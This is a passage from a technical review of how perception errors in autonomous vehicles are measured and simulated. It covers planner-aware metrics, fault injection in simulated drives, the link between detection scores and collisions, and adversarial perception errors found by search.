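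TIP does worse on the last two rows, where it scores the missed obstacle and the phantom equally, as PKL did. It adds the margin by which the right action is really better to the margin by which the wrong action appears better, which gives 99 + 2 for the missed obstacle and 2 + 99 for the phantom. A real planner also considers light braking or steering around the obstacle, which can break the tie. Still, using utilities isn't enough to separate a crash from a needless stop, because the metric has to evaluate the chosen action in the true state of the world to do that, as in the last column.

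### How TIP compares with PKL

Li and Yang regard it as an advantage that TIP responds to errors even when the planner's decision doesn't change, because this reveals errors that happened to do no harm. In one synthetic scene, phantom vehicles on both sides left the ego vehicle's path almost unchanged, and PKL was about 0.2. TIP was −62 because, in the planner's input, that path now ran through a tight gap between two cars.

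In a scene with real detector errors, the ego vehicle was already moving slowly and braking gently when the detector reported a nonexistent object close in front. The planned position changed little, so PKL was only 0.8, compared with 8.1 for the detector overall. But the plan involved braking with a jerk of 76 m/s³, far above the usual limit of about 1 m/s³. TIP was −115, compared with −10.5 overall.

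Li and Yang then asked 10 human drivers to compare 258 pairs of scenarios with real perception errors, all of them pairs that the metrics ranked differently. The drivers agreed with TIP over NDS in 82% of cases and over PKL in 61%. TIP's lead over PKL is modest, and the panel was small. Li and Yang also scored three detectors with NDS, PKL and TIP, and all three metrics ranked the detectors in the same order.

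Both planner-based metrics were still useful for guiding training. Over 15 rounds of training, the NDS of QCraft's detector tended to keep rising, but neither PKL nor TIP improved much after the seventh round. The later rounds may have improved detection mainly for objects that weren't relevant to planning.

### Weighting errors by the gradient of a cost

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object to PKL because it relies on one neural planner. A worse score may be due to either the detector or the planner, and many real vehicles use other kinds of planner. They instead use only a cost function, a formula for how undesirable a situation is, which many different planners could minimise.

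Their cost function adds up terms for straying from the lane, pointing the wrong way, being far from the goal, steering or accelerating hard, and getting close to other road users. They chose the weights that best explained how human drivers had driven in 128 nuScenes scenes. Paths that minimised the function stayed close to the human ones, and the largest error in each scene averaged about 0.6 to 0.7 m in each direction.

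The gradient of this cost with respect to an object's position states how quickly the cost changes as the object moves. A large gradient means that a small position error matters. Ivanovic and Pavone use it to weight ordinary error measures:

weighted error = average over objects of (weight from the gradient × ordinary error)

In a simulated head-on encounter, two predictions of the other vehicle's path had identical ordinary errors. The gradient was 0.90 for the prediction that veered into the ego vehicle's path and 0.21 for the one that veered away. The gradient at the other vehicle's true future position was 0.57. The formula adds only the excess over that value to a base weight of 1, so the first prediction received a weight of 1.33 and the second a weight of 1.

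For detection, the metric makes the matching rule stricter by dividing the allowed distance between a detection and the real object by 1 plus the gradient. With a gradient of 1, a 2 m limit becomes 1 m. MEGVII's average precision fell under this rule. A stricter rule cannot raise the score, so the fall shows only that some of MEGVII's position errors involved objects that mattered to the plan.

Gradients describe only small changes well. Li and Yang illustrate this with the cost function 1/d, where d is the distance to an object. The gradient of this cost function has magnitude 1/d².

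| True distance | Perceived distance | Gradient × error | Actual change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.9 m | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| 2 m | 2.5 m | 0.125 | 0.100 |

The gradient method ranks the second error as worse, although the first changes the cost more. A missed car or a phantom object is a much larger change than either error, so the method is better suited to position errors.

### Scoring the chosen action against the true scene

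The "utility lost" in the worked case is called regret in decision theory. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, used it to find the moments when a vehicle's wrong predictions of other drivers had led to a bad decision. Regret was difficult to compare between scenes because the hand-tuned rewards weren't comparable. In one simulated scene, the vehicle predicted that a stopped truck would move off, began a lane change and crashed, with a regret of 11.4. In another, it swerved aggressively to avoid nearby traffic, with a slightly higher regret of 11.7.

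Nakamura and colleagues therefore converted the rewards into probabilities that rise exponentially with reward, and measured how much less likely the chosen action was than the best one. The result was 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve. Using probabilities also extends the method to planners that have no explicit reward.

Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, apply similar reasoning to object detection. They run the same camera-based detector on each image at low and high resolution, pass both object lists to the same controller, and score both decisions against the true scene. In the braking test, the controller checks for objects in a corridor 2.4 m wide and either keeps its speed, decelerates or brakes hard. The loss penalises braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing commands.

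Across all 850 annotated nuScenes scenes, higher resolution changed the loss in 2,893 of 34,149 frames, and in 47% of those it made the decision worse. In one frame, the sharper image let the detector find a bus that it had missed at low resolution. The bus was outside the ego vehicle's path, but the software misjudged its position from the image and placed it in the path, so the controller braked hard. A detection score can count detecting the bus as an improvement, although the decision got worse.

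### How much the score depends on the planner

A planner that ignored its object list would give every detector a perfect PKL of 0, because P and Q would always be identical. Real planners differ less starkly, but Pham Cong and Luong still found large differences. They used PKL and TIP, both computed with the PKL planner, to pick up to a fifth of all frames, choosing those in which higher resolution would help most. They then calculated the share of the best possible gain that this selection achieved under three ways of judging the decision.

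| Method of choosing frames | PKL planner, judged against its own plan from the true objects | PKL planner, judged against the human driver's path | Braking controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKL | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| TIP | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Risk-weighted detection errors | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Random choice | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The high values in the first column partly result from how PKL is defined, since it compares exactly those two plans. With a different controller, PKL loses most of its advantage, and a risk-weighted detection score does better without running any planner. The uncertainty is considerable, with a 95% interval for PKL of 0.01 to 0.43 for the braking controller. Higher resolution affected both the PKL planner and the braking controller in 79 frames, and in 40 of those it helped one and harmed the other.

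The same test compared two published planners on nuPlan, a dataset for evaluating planners. Changing the resolution altered the safety loss in 45 of 1,440 situations for PDM-Closed, but in only five for IDM, a simple car-following model.

A metric's dependence on the planner can also be informative. Li and Yang simulated a vehicle with two driving styles that missed a stationary car while travelling at 14 m/s. The comfort-oriented version braked at no more than 4 m/s² and needed about 30 m to stop. For this version, TIP rated a miss at 30 m as worse than one at 20 m, because at 20 m the vehicle would have crashed even if it had detected the car. PKL rated the closer miss as worse. TIP's order is reasonable, but the closer miss isn't harmless, because detecting the car at 20 m would still have cut the impact speed from 14 to about 8 m/s, assuming a 0.3-second delay before braking.

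Li and Yang conclude that developers should validate the planner before using it to score perception, and should compare scores only if they come from the same planner. Their planner averaged 111 miles between human interventions in road tests, whereas the PKL planner was validated on about 4,000 recorded trajectories. A team that develops one vehicle would naturally choose the planner that the vehicle will use, but an update to that planner can then change every score.

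A public benchmark has no specific planner to run, so *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a compromise. Its planning-aware average precision leaves out hidden objects and those with little influence on the vehicle's path. It also matches boxes by their corners instead of their centres, because the corners determine how much room the vehicle has to pass. Because the metric doesn't run a planner, the score is the same for every vehicle, even if one would have stopped in time and another would not. It takes driving experiments to find out whether either kind of score, with or without a planner, predicts how well a vehicle drives in a closed loop.

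## Injecting perception errors into simulated driving

Researchers use fault injection to find out whether a wrong plan ends in a collision. They put a perception error into a simulated drive, let the vehicle act on it, and compare the result with the same drive without the error. In a simulator they can change only the error, whereas on real roads perception systems tend to miss pedestrians in darkness or rain, which also make driving harder in other ways.

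### Where the error enters

Testers can inject perception errors by corrupting sensor data, for example by blurring a camera image or deleting lidar points. The vehicle's own detector and tracker then turn the damage into missed, phantom or misplaced objects. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit with 94 routines for corrupting sensor data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The faults come from hardware, the environment, calibration, software or a combination of these. Each routine has four levels of severity, and a schedule sets the run of frames in which the fault is active. The paper's examples use recorded data, so no vehicle responds to the faults. An older tool, AVFI, corrupts camera or lidar input while a system drives in the CARLA simulator.

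Sensor-level injection gives reliable results only if the simulated sensors are realistic. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares simulated camera images with real ones, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. Pure simulation scored 0.21 for scenes with obstacles, and a mixed-reality set-up scored 0.93. An end-to-end driving model drove worse on the simulated images even in ordinary scenarios. A missed object in such a simulation may therefore come from the unrealistic image instead of the injected fault. Rendering every image and lidar scan at full resolution also takes a lot of computing power.

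A tester can also disturb the computation inside the detector. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench that flips bits in processor and graphics-card registers and lets the wrong values pass through later calculations. This can show whether the rest of the software tolerates a hardware fault, but the result applies only to that network on that hardware. The bench also delays sensor timestamps and shifts the stored mounting positions of the sensors.

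Changing the object list gives the most control. The tester can, for example, delete one pedestrian for exactly 1.2 seconds, and the simulation runs fast because it doesn't render sensor data. But no perception software runs, so the tester has to specify how often the error occurs, how large it is and how long it lasts.

### Hand-set errors in Apollo

A perception error model is a program that takes the simulator's true object list and returns a version with errors. In their 2020 experiments, Piazzoni and colleagues set the errors by hand. They added a virtual sensor to the LGSVL simulator. The sensor applied the error model and sent the resulting list directly to the decision-making software in Apollo 3.5, bypassing Apollo's perception software.

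To make a car disappear and reappear, they used a Markov chain with two states, detected and undetected. At each step, the chain loses a detected object with probability a and finds an undetected one with probability b. Over a long run,

share of time detected = b / (a + b)

average gap = 1/b steps

Two chains can have the same share but very different gaps. The table assumes ten steps a second. Its last column uses the earlier example of the stopped car, in which a miss that began at 40 m could last 1.4 seconds before a collision became unavoidable.

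| | a | b | Share of time detected | Average gap | Gaps longer than 1.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short gaps | 0.10 | 0.30 | 75% | 0.33 s | 0.7% |
| Long gaps | 0.03 | 0.09 | 75% | 1.1 s | 27% |

The short-gap chain loses the car more than three times as often but produces about a twelfth as many gaps longer than 1.4 seconds.

Apollo's driving showed the same pattern. When it followed a car to a red light, the share of runs without a collision rose with the share of time it detected the car, but only up to about 75%. The longest gap in detection had a much larger effect. Apollo could avoid a collision even when it failed to detect the car most of the time, as long as each gap was short.

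Random position errors made little difference to how close Apollo came to a pedestrian. The largest errors had a standard deviation of 12% in distance and 1.5 degrees in direction, which at 50 m is 6 m in distance and 1.3 m sideways. But in the test with a pedestrian standing in the road, Apollo failed even with little or no error. Piazzoni and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in Apollo's decision-making. If a vehicle fails a scenario even with a perfect object list, that scenario can't show how much harm perception errors do, so every injection experiment needs error-free runs for comparison.

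In another test, the position of a jaywalking pedestrian was always correct, but the model sometimes made Apollo treat the pedestrian as a new obstacle. As the probability of this approached 0.5 per frame, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and it didn't brake. Uber's system in Tempe lost Herzberg's motion history in a similar way. The car ahead was always in Apollo's path, so Apollo could respond to it without knowing its history. But to brake for a pedestrian who is still beside the lane, the software has to predict that the pedestrian will cross.

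### Errors fitted to recorded drives

Hand-set errors show what would happen if perception failed in a certain way, but not whether it does. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) therefore fitted an error model to real data. They replayed the 1,000 recordings in nuScenes through Apollo's perception software and compared its object lists with the human annotations. A detection counted as a match if it lay within 10 m of the real object.

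They then divided the area around the vehicle into sectors of 30 degrees and rings 10 m deep, and split each cell by how much of the object was visible. Each combination has seven parameters. Two are the probabilities of the Markov chain, and the other five describe a normal distribution of position errors: the average error in distance and in direction, the spread of each, and the correlation between them. Some cells contain few objects, so the fitting procedure pulls their values towards those of neighbouring cells.

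The model reproduces runs of missed frames and the decline in detection with distance and when something blocks the view. It doesn't produce phantom objects or errors in class, size or heading. It draws a new position error at every step, so an error can't drift slowly as a tracker's might. Because nuScenes has two annotated frames a second, detection gaps shorter than half a second don't show up in the data. The simulated chain also has to run at the rate of the fitted data, because stepping it ten times a second would make every gap a fifth as long.

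Piazzoni and colleagues fitted the model three times, using Apollo's output from the front camera alone, from the lidar alone, and from camera, lidar and radar together. They ran Apollo 5.0 with each version 500 times in three scenarios. In the first, a pedestrian jaywalks in front of the ego vehicle, in the second, the ego vehicle comes up behind a car driving at 7 m/s, and the third combines the two. They treated any approach closer than 1 m as seriously as a collision.

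| Sensors behind the error model | Jaywalker: runs closer than 1 m | Slower car: runs closer than 1 m | Both: runs closer than 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The detection rates did not predict this. For objects straight ahead, the camera's detection rate fell more slowly with distance than those of the other two set-ups, and the camera detected the jaywalker about as often as they did. But its position errors were so large that Apollo didn't recognise that a collision was coming. The combined scenario was safer than the one with only the jaywalker because Apollo drove more slowly when there were two obstacles.

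Position errors mattered here, although they had hardly mattered in 2020, probably because the fitted camera errors were larger or more one-sided than the hand-set ones. The matching rule contributes to this because its 10 m limit counts a pedestrian whom the camera places 9 m too far away as detected, with a large position error. Under nuScenes' own 2 m limit, the same detection would count as a miss and a phantom, and this model would have left out the phantom.

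Even if none of the 500 runs fails, the true failure rate in that scenario could be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence, so the zeros don't prove that the lidar set-ups are safe. The model also can't produce the phantom braking that a real lidar detector might cause, and it covers only the conditions in its data. Piazzoni and colleagues note that simulating rain or fog requires recordings made in those conditions.

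### EMPERROR and the search for harmful errors

Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *EMPERROR*, used a neural network as the error model so they could include phantoms and errors that depend on the whole scene. They trained it to imitate three camera-based detectors: DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR. They trained the detectors on one part of nuScenes and collected their errors on another, because a detector performs unusually well on images it was trained on.

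EMPERROR receives the true objects and the map. For each real object, and for 128 spare slots that can become phantom objects, it computes a probability distribution over hidden variables that describe the error. Each draw from these distributions is decoded into a complete list of boxes, so repeated draws give different plausible lists for the same scene.

To test how closely their model imitates a detector, Hanselmann and colleagues plotted precision against recall for both and measured the area between the two curves. For DETR3D the area was 0.038, compared with 0.052 for the best of the simpler models. Without the phantom slots, it rose to 0.051. The model's position and speed errors also matched DETR3D's more closely than the simpler models' did, but its heading errors did not (0.060 against 0.059).

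They then searched for errors that would make a planner collide. The planner was a network trained to imitate human driving and plan three seconds ahead. The search starts from the most likely errors and changes the hidden variables in up to 100 small steps, each meant to bring the planned path closer to another road user. No variable may move more than a set number of standard deviations from its average. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path hits something.

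| Planner's input | DETR3D | BEVFormer | StreamPETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real detector's output | 3.40% | 3.20% | 3.40% |
| EMPERROR's most likely errors | 3.56% | 3.36% | 3.58% |
| Harmful errors within 1 standard deviation | 4.27% | 4.47% | 4.77% |
| Harmful errors within 2 standard deviations | 5.09% | 5.27% | 5.35% |
| Harmful errors within 3 standard deviations | 5.88% | 6.20% | 6.28% |

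The widest search raised the collision rate by 65% to 85% (2.3 to 2.8 percentage points) compared with EMPERROR's most likely errors. The harmful errors mostly affected speed, for example by making the planner accelerate or brake suddenly in stationary traffic.

The errors that led to these collisions were no larger than DETR3D's own errors on the same recordings. This is good evidence that each error is plausible on its own, but it doesn't show that the errors are likely to occur together. For example, a normally distributed variable is more than two standard deviations above its average about 2.3% of the time, but five independent ones are all that high at once only about six times in a billion. Hanselmann and colleagues reduce this problem by penalising unlikely combinations during the search.

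The test was also open-loop, and the planner made only one plan. In a real drive, the vehicle would replan a fraction of a second later with a new object list, so an error that was harmful in the test might have no effect if it lasted for only one frame.

### 18,356 drives across one intersection

Nascimento and colleagues varied the errors systematically instead of searching for the worst ones. In their simulations, an automated car starts 250 m from the intersection and has to cross a one-way street. Five cars with right of way approach from the left, accelerating to as much as 54 km/h. The controller predicts when the intersection will be free, picks the nearest gap it can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts the car's speed to arrive in the middle of that gap. A run ends when the car crosses, collides or stops for good.

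The researchers changed the list of crossing cars in six ways:

- A missed detection removes one of the first three cars.
- A phantom adds a car.
- A blind region hides every car within a sector 40, 50 or 60 degrees wide on the left.
- Angular drift rotates the perceived positions by 5 to 25 degrees to the left or right.
- Linear drift multiplies every car's distance to the intersection by the same random factor, between 0 and 2.
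- Latency delays the list by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds.

They combined 20 such settings with five probabilities and two kinds of persistence, and ran each of the 200 combinations about 50 times. They compared the resulting 9,661 runs with 8,695 runs without injection. All the runs included ordinary sensor noise, so perception was slightly imperfect even without injection.

The study reports its collision results as odds ratios. If p is the probability of a collision, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio is the odds with injected errors divided by the odds without them. The study's regression figures imply a collision rate of about 1.3% without injection, or odds of 0.0132. Injection multiplied the odds by 3.09 overall, to 0.041, which corresponds to a collision rate of 3.9%. The odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the probabilities here because collisions were rare. If half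 the runs had ended in a collision without injection, an odds ratio of 3.09 would have raised the share only to 76%.

The collision rates in the table are calculated from the odds ratios in the same way.

| Injected error | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Collision rate | Change in mean minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | 5.20 (3.91 to 6.88) | 6.4% | −1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 (3.69 to 6.54) | 6.1% | −1.85 m |
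| Angular drift | 2.52 (1.94 to 3.27) | 3.2% | −1.72 m |
| Phantom | 2.23 (1.53 to 3.17) | 2.9% | −1.60 m |
| Latency | 1.81 (1.11 to 2.81) | 2.3% | −1.11 m |
| Linear drift | 1.46 (0.68 to 2.74) | 1.9% | −1.52 m |

The interval for linear drift includes 1, so the rise is not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that linear drift is harmless, because it was tested at only one setting, and therefore in only about 500 runs, and the interval extends from a fall in the odds to a 2.7-fold rise.

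The averages also combine settings with very different effects. Angular drift of 25 degrees to the right multiplied the collision odds by 7.23, but leftward drift had no significant effect at any angle tested. If the researchers had tested only rightward drift, the odds ratio for drift would have been about 4.4, close to that of a blind region. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect. Errors involving either of the first two cars multiplied the odds by 5 or 6, while errors involving the third car cut them to about a quarter of the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout and timing of this scenario. The order of the six error types could change if traffic came from the right or the gaps between the cars were different.

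The controller is also much simpler than Apollo's planner. A run in which the car never crosses counts as collision-free, so the odds ratio for phantoms does not measure any needless waiting they cause.

### How often the error occurs, and for how long

The probability of an error had a stronger effect on collisions than its type.

| Probability of the error | Odds ratio for a collision | Change in mean minimum distance |
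|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 (not significant) | −1.62 m |
| 5% | 1.00 (not significant) | −1.57 m |
| 10% | 2.36 | −1.55 m |
| 25% | 3.47 | −1.52 m |
| 50% | 8.53 | −1.77 m |

The overall odds ratio of 3.09 is an average over these five probabilities, which the researchers chose rather than measured on a real system. A study that tested only 1% and 5% would have found no rise in collisions.

For intermittent errors, the program applies the probability in a new random draw every 14.5-millisecond cycle. For permanent errors, it draws once at the start, and the error either lasts for the whole run or never appears. Intermittent errors multiplied the collision odds by 2.34 and permanent ones by 3.86.

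The figure for permanent errors understates how dangerous they are. The five probabilities average 18%, so about 82% of the "permanent" runs contained no injected error. If those runs had the baseline collision rate, about one in five of the runs with an injected error must have ended in a collision.

The same arithmetic makes the distance results doubtful. The mean minimum distance fell from 8.62 m without injection to 7.02 m with it, and by 1.73 m in the permanent condition. If only 18% of those runs contained an error and the rest matched the baseline, the distance in the affected runs must have fallen by 9.5 m on average, which is more than the entire baseline distance of 8.62 m. The distance also fell about as much at a probability of 1% as at 50%. Some other difference between the baseline and injection runs probably caused much of the drop. The collision results are more credible because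 they stay near the baseline when errors are rare and rise steadily as errors become more common. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often each error was actually active.

### Checking that injected errors are realistic

Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid if the vehicle behaves as it would with the real perception system. If the model imitates a detector that runs on simulated sensor data, researchers can check this directly by running both in the same simulator. If the detector runs on real data, they need physical tests. Most researchers use a weaker check and compare only the size and distribution of the errors.

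Innes and Ramamoorthy, who use error models to estimate how often emergency braking fails, argue that a simulation doesn't have to look real if the planner receives errors with the same distribution as the real ones. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites this argument in support of perception error models.

But the distribution has to include timing, because a check of detection rates alone would pass both the short-gap and the long-gap chain. In the intersection study, an intermittent error with a probability of 50% lasts 29 milliseconds on average, and a miss of one full second would require 69 consecutive draws to produce an error. Real detectors can lose an object for much longer, as Apollo did with the deer it never detected. The errors are also injected after perception, so no tracker bridges the short gaps. The intermittent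 condition therefore has too few long misses and far too many short ones.

Errors also affect several objects at once. Low sun, for example, can hide everyone in one direction. A model that treats each object separately, like the one fitted to nuScenes, rarely removes three neighbouring pedestrians together. EMPERROR can represent such joint errors because it processes the whole scene.

Hanselmann and colleagues came closest to checking behaviour on real data. The planned path was on average 1.23 m from the human driver's path with DETR3D's real output, and 1.22 m with EMPERROR's most likely errors. The collision rates were 3.40% and 3.56%. These similar averages support the model, but the planner may have failed in different scenes. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few moments just before a crash, so the errors predicted by any model fitted to them are least certain in the situations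 that matter most in a closed-loop test.

Even with a perfect model of perception errors, researchers still need to check the rest of the simulation, including the tyres, the brakes and the other drivers. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simulator can give false confidence by hiding failures that occur on the road, or raise false alarms by showing failures that don't. Of the 235 studies it reviews on the gap between simulation and reality, only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor realism together with driving behaviour. Even these combined measurements don't establish which differences change the outcome of a test. Researchers could partly test this by feeding the same wrong object list to a simulated vehicle and a real one on a closed track, with a foam dummy as the pedestrian, and comparing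 where the two vehicles stop.

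## Which perception scores predict driving performance

Developers usually choose between detectors by their offline scores, because testing every candidate in closed-loop driving takes far longer. This makes sense only if better scores mean safer driving. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, Lopez and colleagues, 2018) found that two end-to-end driving models with identical prediction errors on recorded data could drive very differently. Nobody measured how object detectors' offline scores relate to driving performance until 2023.

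### Sixteen detectors and one planner

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one twice, after 36 and 72 hours of training. They tested each of the 16 detectors in the same simulated car on Longest6, a CARLA benchmark with dense traffic and 36 routes about 1.5 km long. They kept the rest of the software the same, including the planner, a neural network called PlanT.

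For each detector, they averaged the offline scores and the driving results over all routes. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two averages, which measures how closely points follow a straight line. It is 0 if there is no linear relation and 1 or −1 if the points lie exactly on a line. The table shows absolute values.

Like PKL, two of the scores compare the plan made from the true objects with the plan made from the detected ones, but they measure the distance between the two paths. If the paths are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3 m apart at four successive points, the average displacement is 1.25 m and the final displacement is 3 m.

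| Offline score | Correlation with CARLA Driving Score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement of the plan | 0.703 | 0.653 |

All five scores were useful guides to driving performance. Calculating them took about four minutes per detector, compared with three days for the closed-loop driving test on one graphics card.

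Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.955, the highest in the study. Schreier and colleagues expected this, since many collisions probably happen when the detector misses something directly in front of the car. The same weighting lowered the correlation with the Driving Score, because it gives higher scores to detectors that make the car cautious, and a cautious car completes less of its route.

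Part of NDS's lead over average precision came from its matching rule. To match a detection to a real object, the study's average precision required their boxes to overlap by 70%, while its NDS required their centres to be within 1 m of each other. Without its terms for position, size, heading and speed errors, NDS still had a correlation of 0.82 with the Driving Score.

### How much weight the correlations can bear

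Sixteen detectors are too few to rank the scores reliably. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of 0.62 to 0.95 for the Driving Score's correlation with NDS and 0.51 to 0.93 for its correlation with average precision. The real uncertainty is larger, because two versions of the same detector probably make similar mistakes.

The offline scores also came from the same drives that produced the collisions. Developers normally have scores from a separate dataset, such as nuScenes, with different streets and traffic. Those scores would probably correlate less with driving performance.

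The simulated car received the true lane and traffic-light states, so the study didn't measure the effects of misread signals. Schreier and colleagues advise against relying on planner-based metrics alone, but they tested displacement, not PKL or TIP, so the case against such metrics isn't settled. Like PKL, displacement can fail to distinguish a needless stop from a failure to brake, because both can move the plan equally far. This may explain why displacement predicted collisions less well than average precision did.

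These results come from only one planner, and another might respond to different errors. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) shows how much the planner can matter. It keeps the perception part of UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, and replaces the learned planner with each of 16 textbook ones in turn. Nine of them scored higher than the learned planner in closed-loop driving, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8.

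### A partial replication with two planners

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating the experiment. They ran each of three published camera detectors on a new vehicle, first as released and then with corrections for the new cameras. They passed the detections to two planners, the rule-based PDM-Closed and the learned Diffusion Planner, in 16-second closed-loop drives. The table gives the share of drives in which the ego vehicle was at fault for a collision.

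| Detector | Vehicle mAP | Collisions with PDM-Closed | Collisions with Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR, as released | 0.029 | 25.8% | 38.3% |
| Autoware's version of StreamPETR, as released | 0.204 | 19.9% | 26.9% |
| Sparse4D v3, as released | 0.346 | 17.0% | 31.0% |
| Autoware's version of StreamPETR, corrected | 0.405 | 12.7% | 27.2% |
| Sparse4D v3, corrected | 0.446 | 15.2% | 27.3% |
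| StreamPETR, corrected | 0.450 | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| True objects | | 6.9% | 29.5% |

Calculated from these figures, the correlation between mAP and collisions is −0.95 for PDM-Closed and −0.81 for Diffusion Planner. Without the uncorrected StreamPETR, which detected almost nothing, it weakens to −0.84 for PDM-Closed and −0.18 for Diffusion Planner. Correcting Autoware's detector doubled its mAP but barely changed how often Diffusion Planner collided.

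Diffusion Planner crashed more often when given the true objects than with four of the six sets of detections, so better perception can do little to reduce its collisions. With PDM-Closed, the better planner, the detector with the fewest collisions ranked third on mAP, so small differences in mAP predicted collisions poorly even there.

These results come from one area, and the other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did. Six sets of detections from three detectors are also weak evidence for any exact correlation. The results do support the broad finding that driving is worse with a very poor detector than with a good one, and they show that the strength of the link between perception scores and driving performance depends on the planner.

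Fairly good detectors are hard to compare in closed-loop tests because collisions are rare. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compared five ways of running perception, each in 465 simulated drives. It counted only collisions that timely braking could have prevented, and found between two and eight for each. If the best and worst were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as two to eight would still occur about 11% of the time. The paper therefore treats the experiment as a test of braking behaviour, not of safety.

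### High-scoring errors that cause collisions

Searching for the worst case gives a very different picture from the correlations. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) looks for "adversarial perception errors", which are object lists that get the highest possible perception scores while still making the planner break a driving rule, in this case by colliding.

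The search has two stages. The first hides one vehicle at a time for the whole simulated drive and keeps the cases that end in a collision. The second uses binary search to trim both ends of the period when the vehicle is hidden, until shortening it further would prevent the collision.

The second stage starts from this gap and makes small random changes, restoring some of the missing detections and adding slight errors in position and heading. If the new list of detections scores higher and the vehicle still crashes, the search keeps that list and continues from there.

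Before the search, the researchers built a perception error model from BEVFusion's output on nuScenes. They then tuned the vehicle's software to cope with ordinary errors, until 100 random samples in each scenario caused no collision. The search still found collisions in all five scenarios. The table gives the results when the search maximised NDS.

| Scenario | Missed detections after stage one | Missed detections after stage two | Mean position error | Final NDS |
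|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 of 465 | 148 of 475 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 of 682 | 67 of 682 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 63 of 341 | 22 of 728 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Turning right | 70 of 817 | 27 of 627 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Turning left | 48 of 378 | 1 of 390 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

In the left turn, the vehicle crashed after one missed detection and an average position error of 6 cm. The search concentrated the errors at moments when the vehicles were close together, which the average does not show. For example, errors of 1.2 m in 20 detections and none in the other 369 would also average about 6 cm. In some cases the errors moved in a consistent direction over several frames, which misled the tracker.

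The researchers also tried a score that penalises long gaps in detection, one of the things NDS ignores. With this score, the search replaced missed detections with position errors. In the right turn, it reduced the misses to six out of 813 and still caused a collision, with a score of 0.98.

Most of these object lists scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's results on nuScenes. The comparison probably overstates their quality, because the search added no phantom objects and left each vehicle's size and speed correct, while a real detector sometimes reports phantoms and misjudges size and speed. The scenarios were also simple, and the other vehicles didn't react to the ego vehicle.

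### Why a good average can't rule out a crash

The two studies from 2023 are compatible because they measure different things. Schreier and colleagues compared averages over whole detectors, and a single dangerous error barely changes an average. At 5 m/s, the 36 routes take about three hours, or 108,000 frames at ten frames a second. If each frame contains ten objects, the detector has about a million objects to detect. Missing a stopped car for two seconds can cause a collision, but it adds only 20 misses and lowers recall by about 0.002 percentage points.

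The correlation between perception scores and driving performance can still be high across detectors, because a detector that misses more objects overall usually has more of these dangerous gaps too. A detector's score roughly predicts how many collisions to expect over many routes, but it puts no upper bound on the harm from any one error.

Sadeghi and colleagues define the worst case as the highest score α at which some object list still makes the vehicle break the rule. The highest score among the failures their search finds is only a lower bound on α. For the left turn, this was an NDS of 0.98, so requiring at least 0.95 in every scene would not have prevented the crash.

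Their result doesn't give a probability either. According to the error model, the adversarial errors were more likely than 95% to 99% of the error sequences in real BEVFusion output, but any exact sequence is rare. For example, if a detector finds a car in 90% of frames, independently each time, the most likely single outcome over 100 frames is that it never misses the car, yet this happens only about once in 38,000 runs.

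The chance of a crash depends on the combined probability of all the error sequences that cause one, which nobody could calculate. Random changes to the harmful errors quickly reduced the share that still caused a crash, while the perception scores stayed high. Each failure therefore seems to occupy a small region, surrounded by harmless errors that score equally high, but there could be many such regions. Even with no collisions in 100 runs of each scenario, the collision rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

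### Scores for the planned path

Developers of end-to-end driving models often score the planned path, because there may be no object list to grade. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, takes a path of four seconds planned from recorded sensor data and simulates the ego vehicle following it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Its total score is

collision score × road score × (5 × TTC score + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

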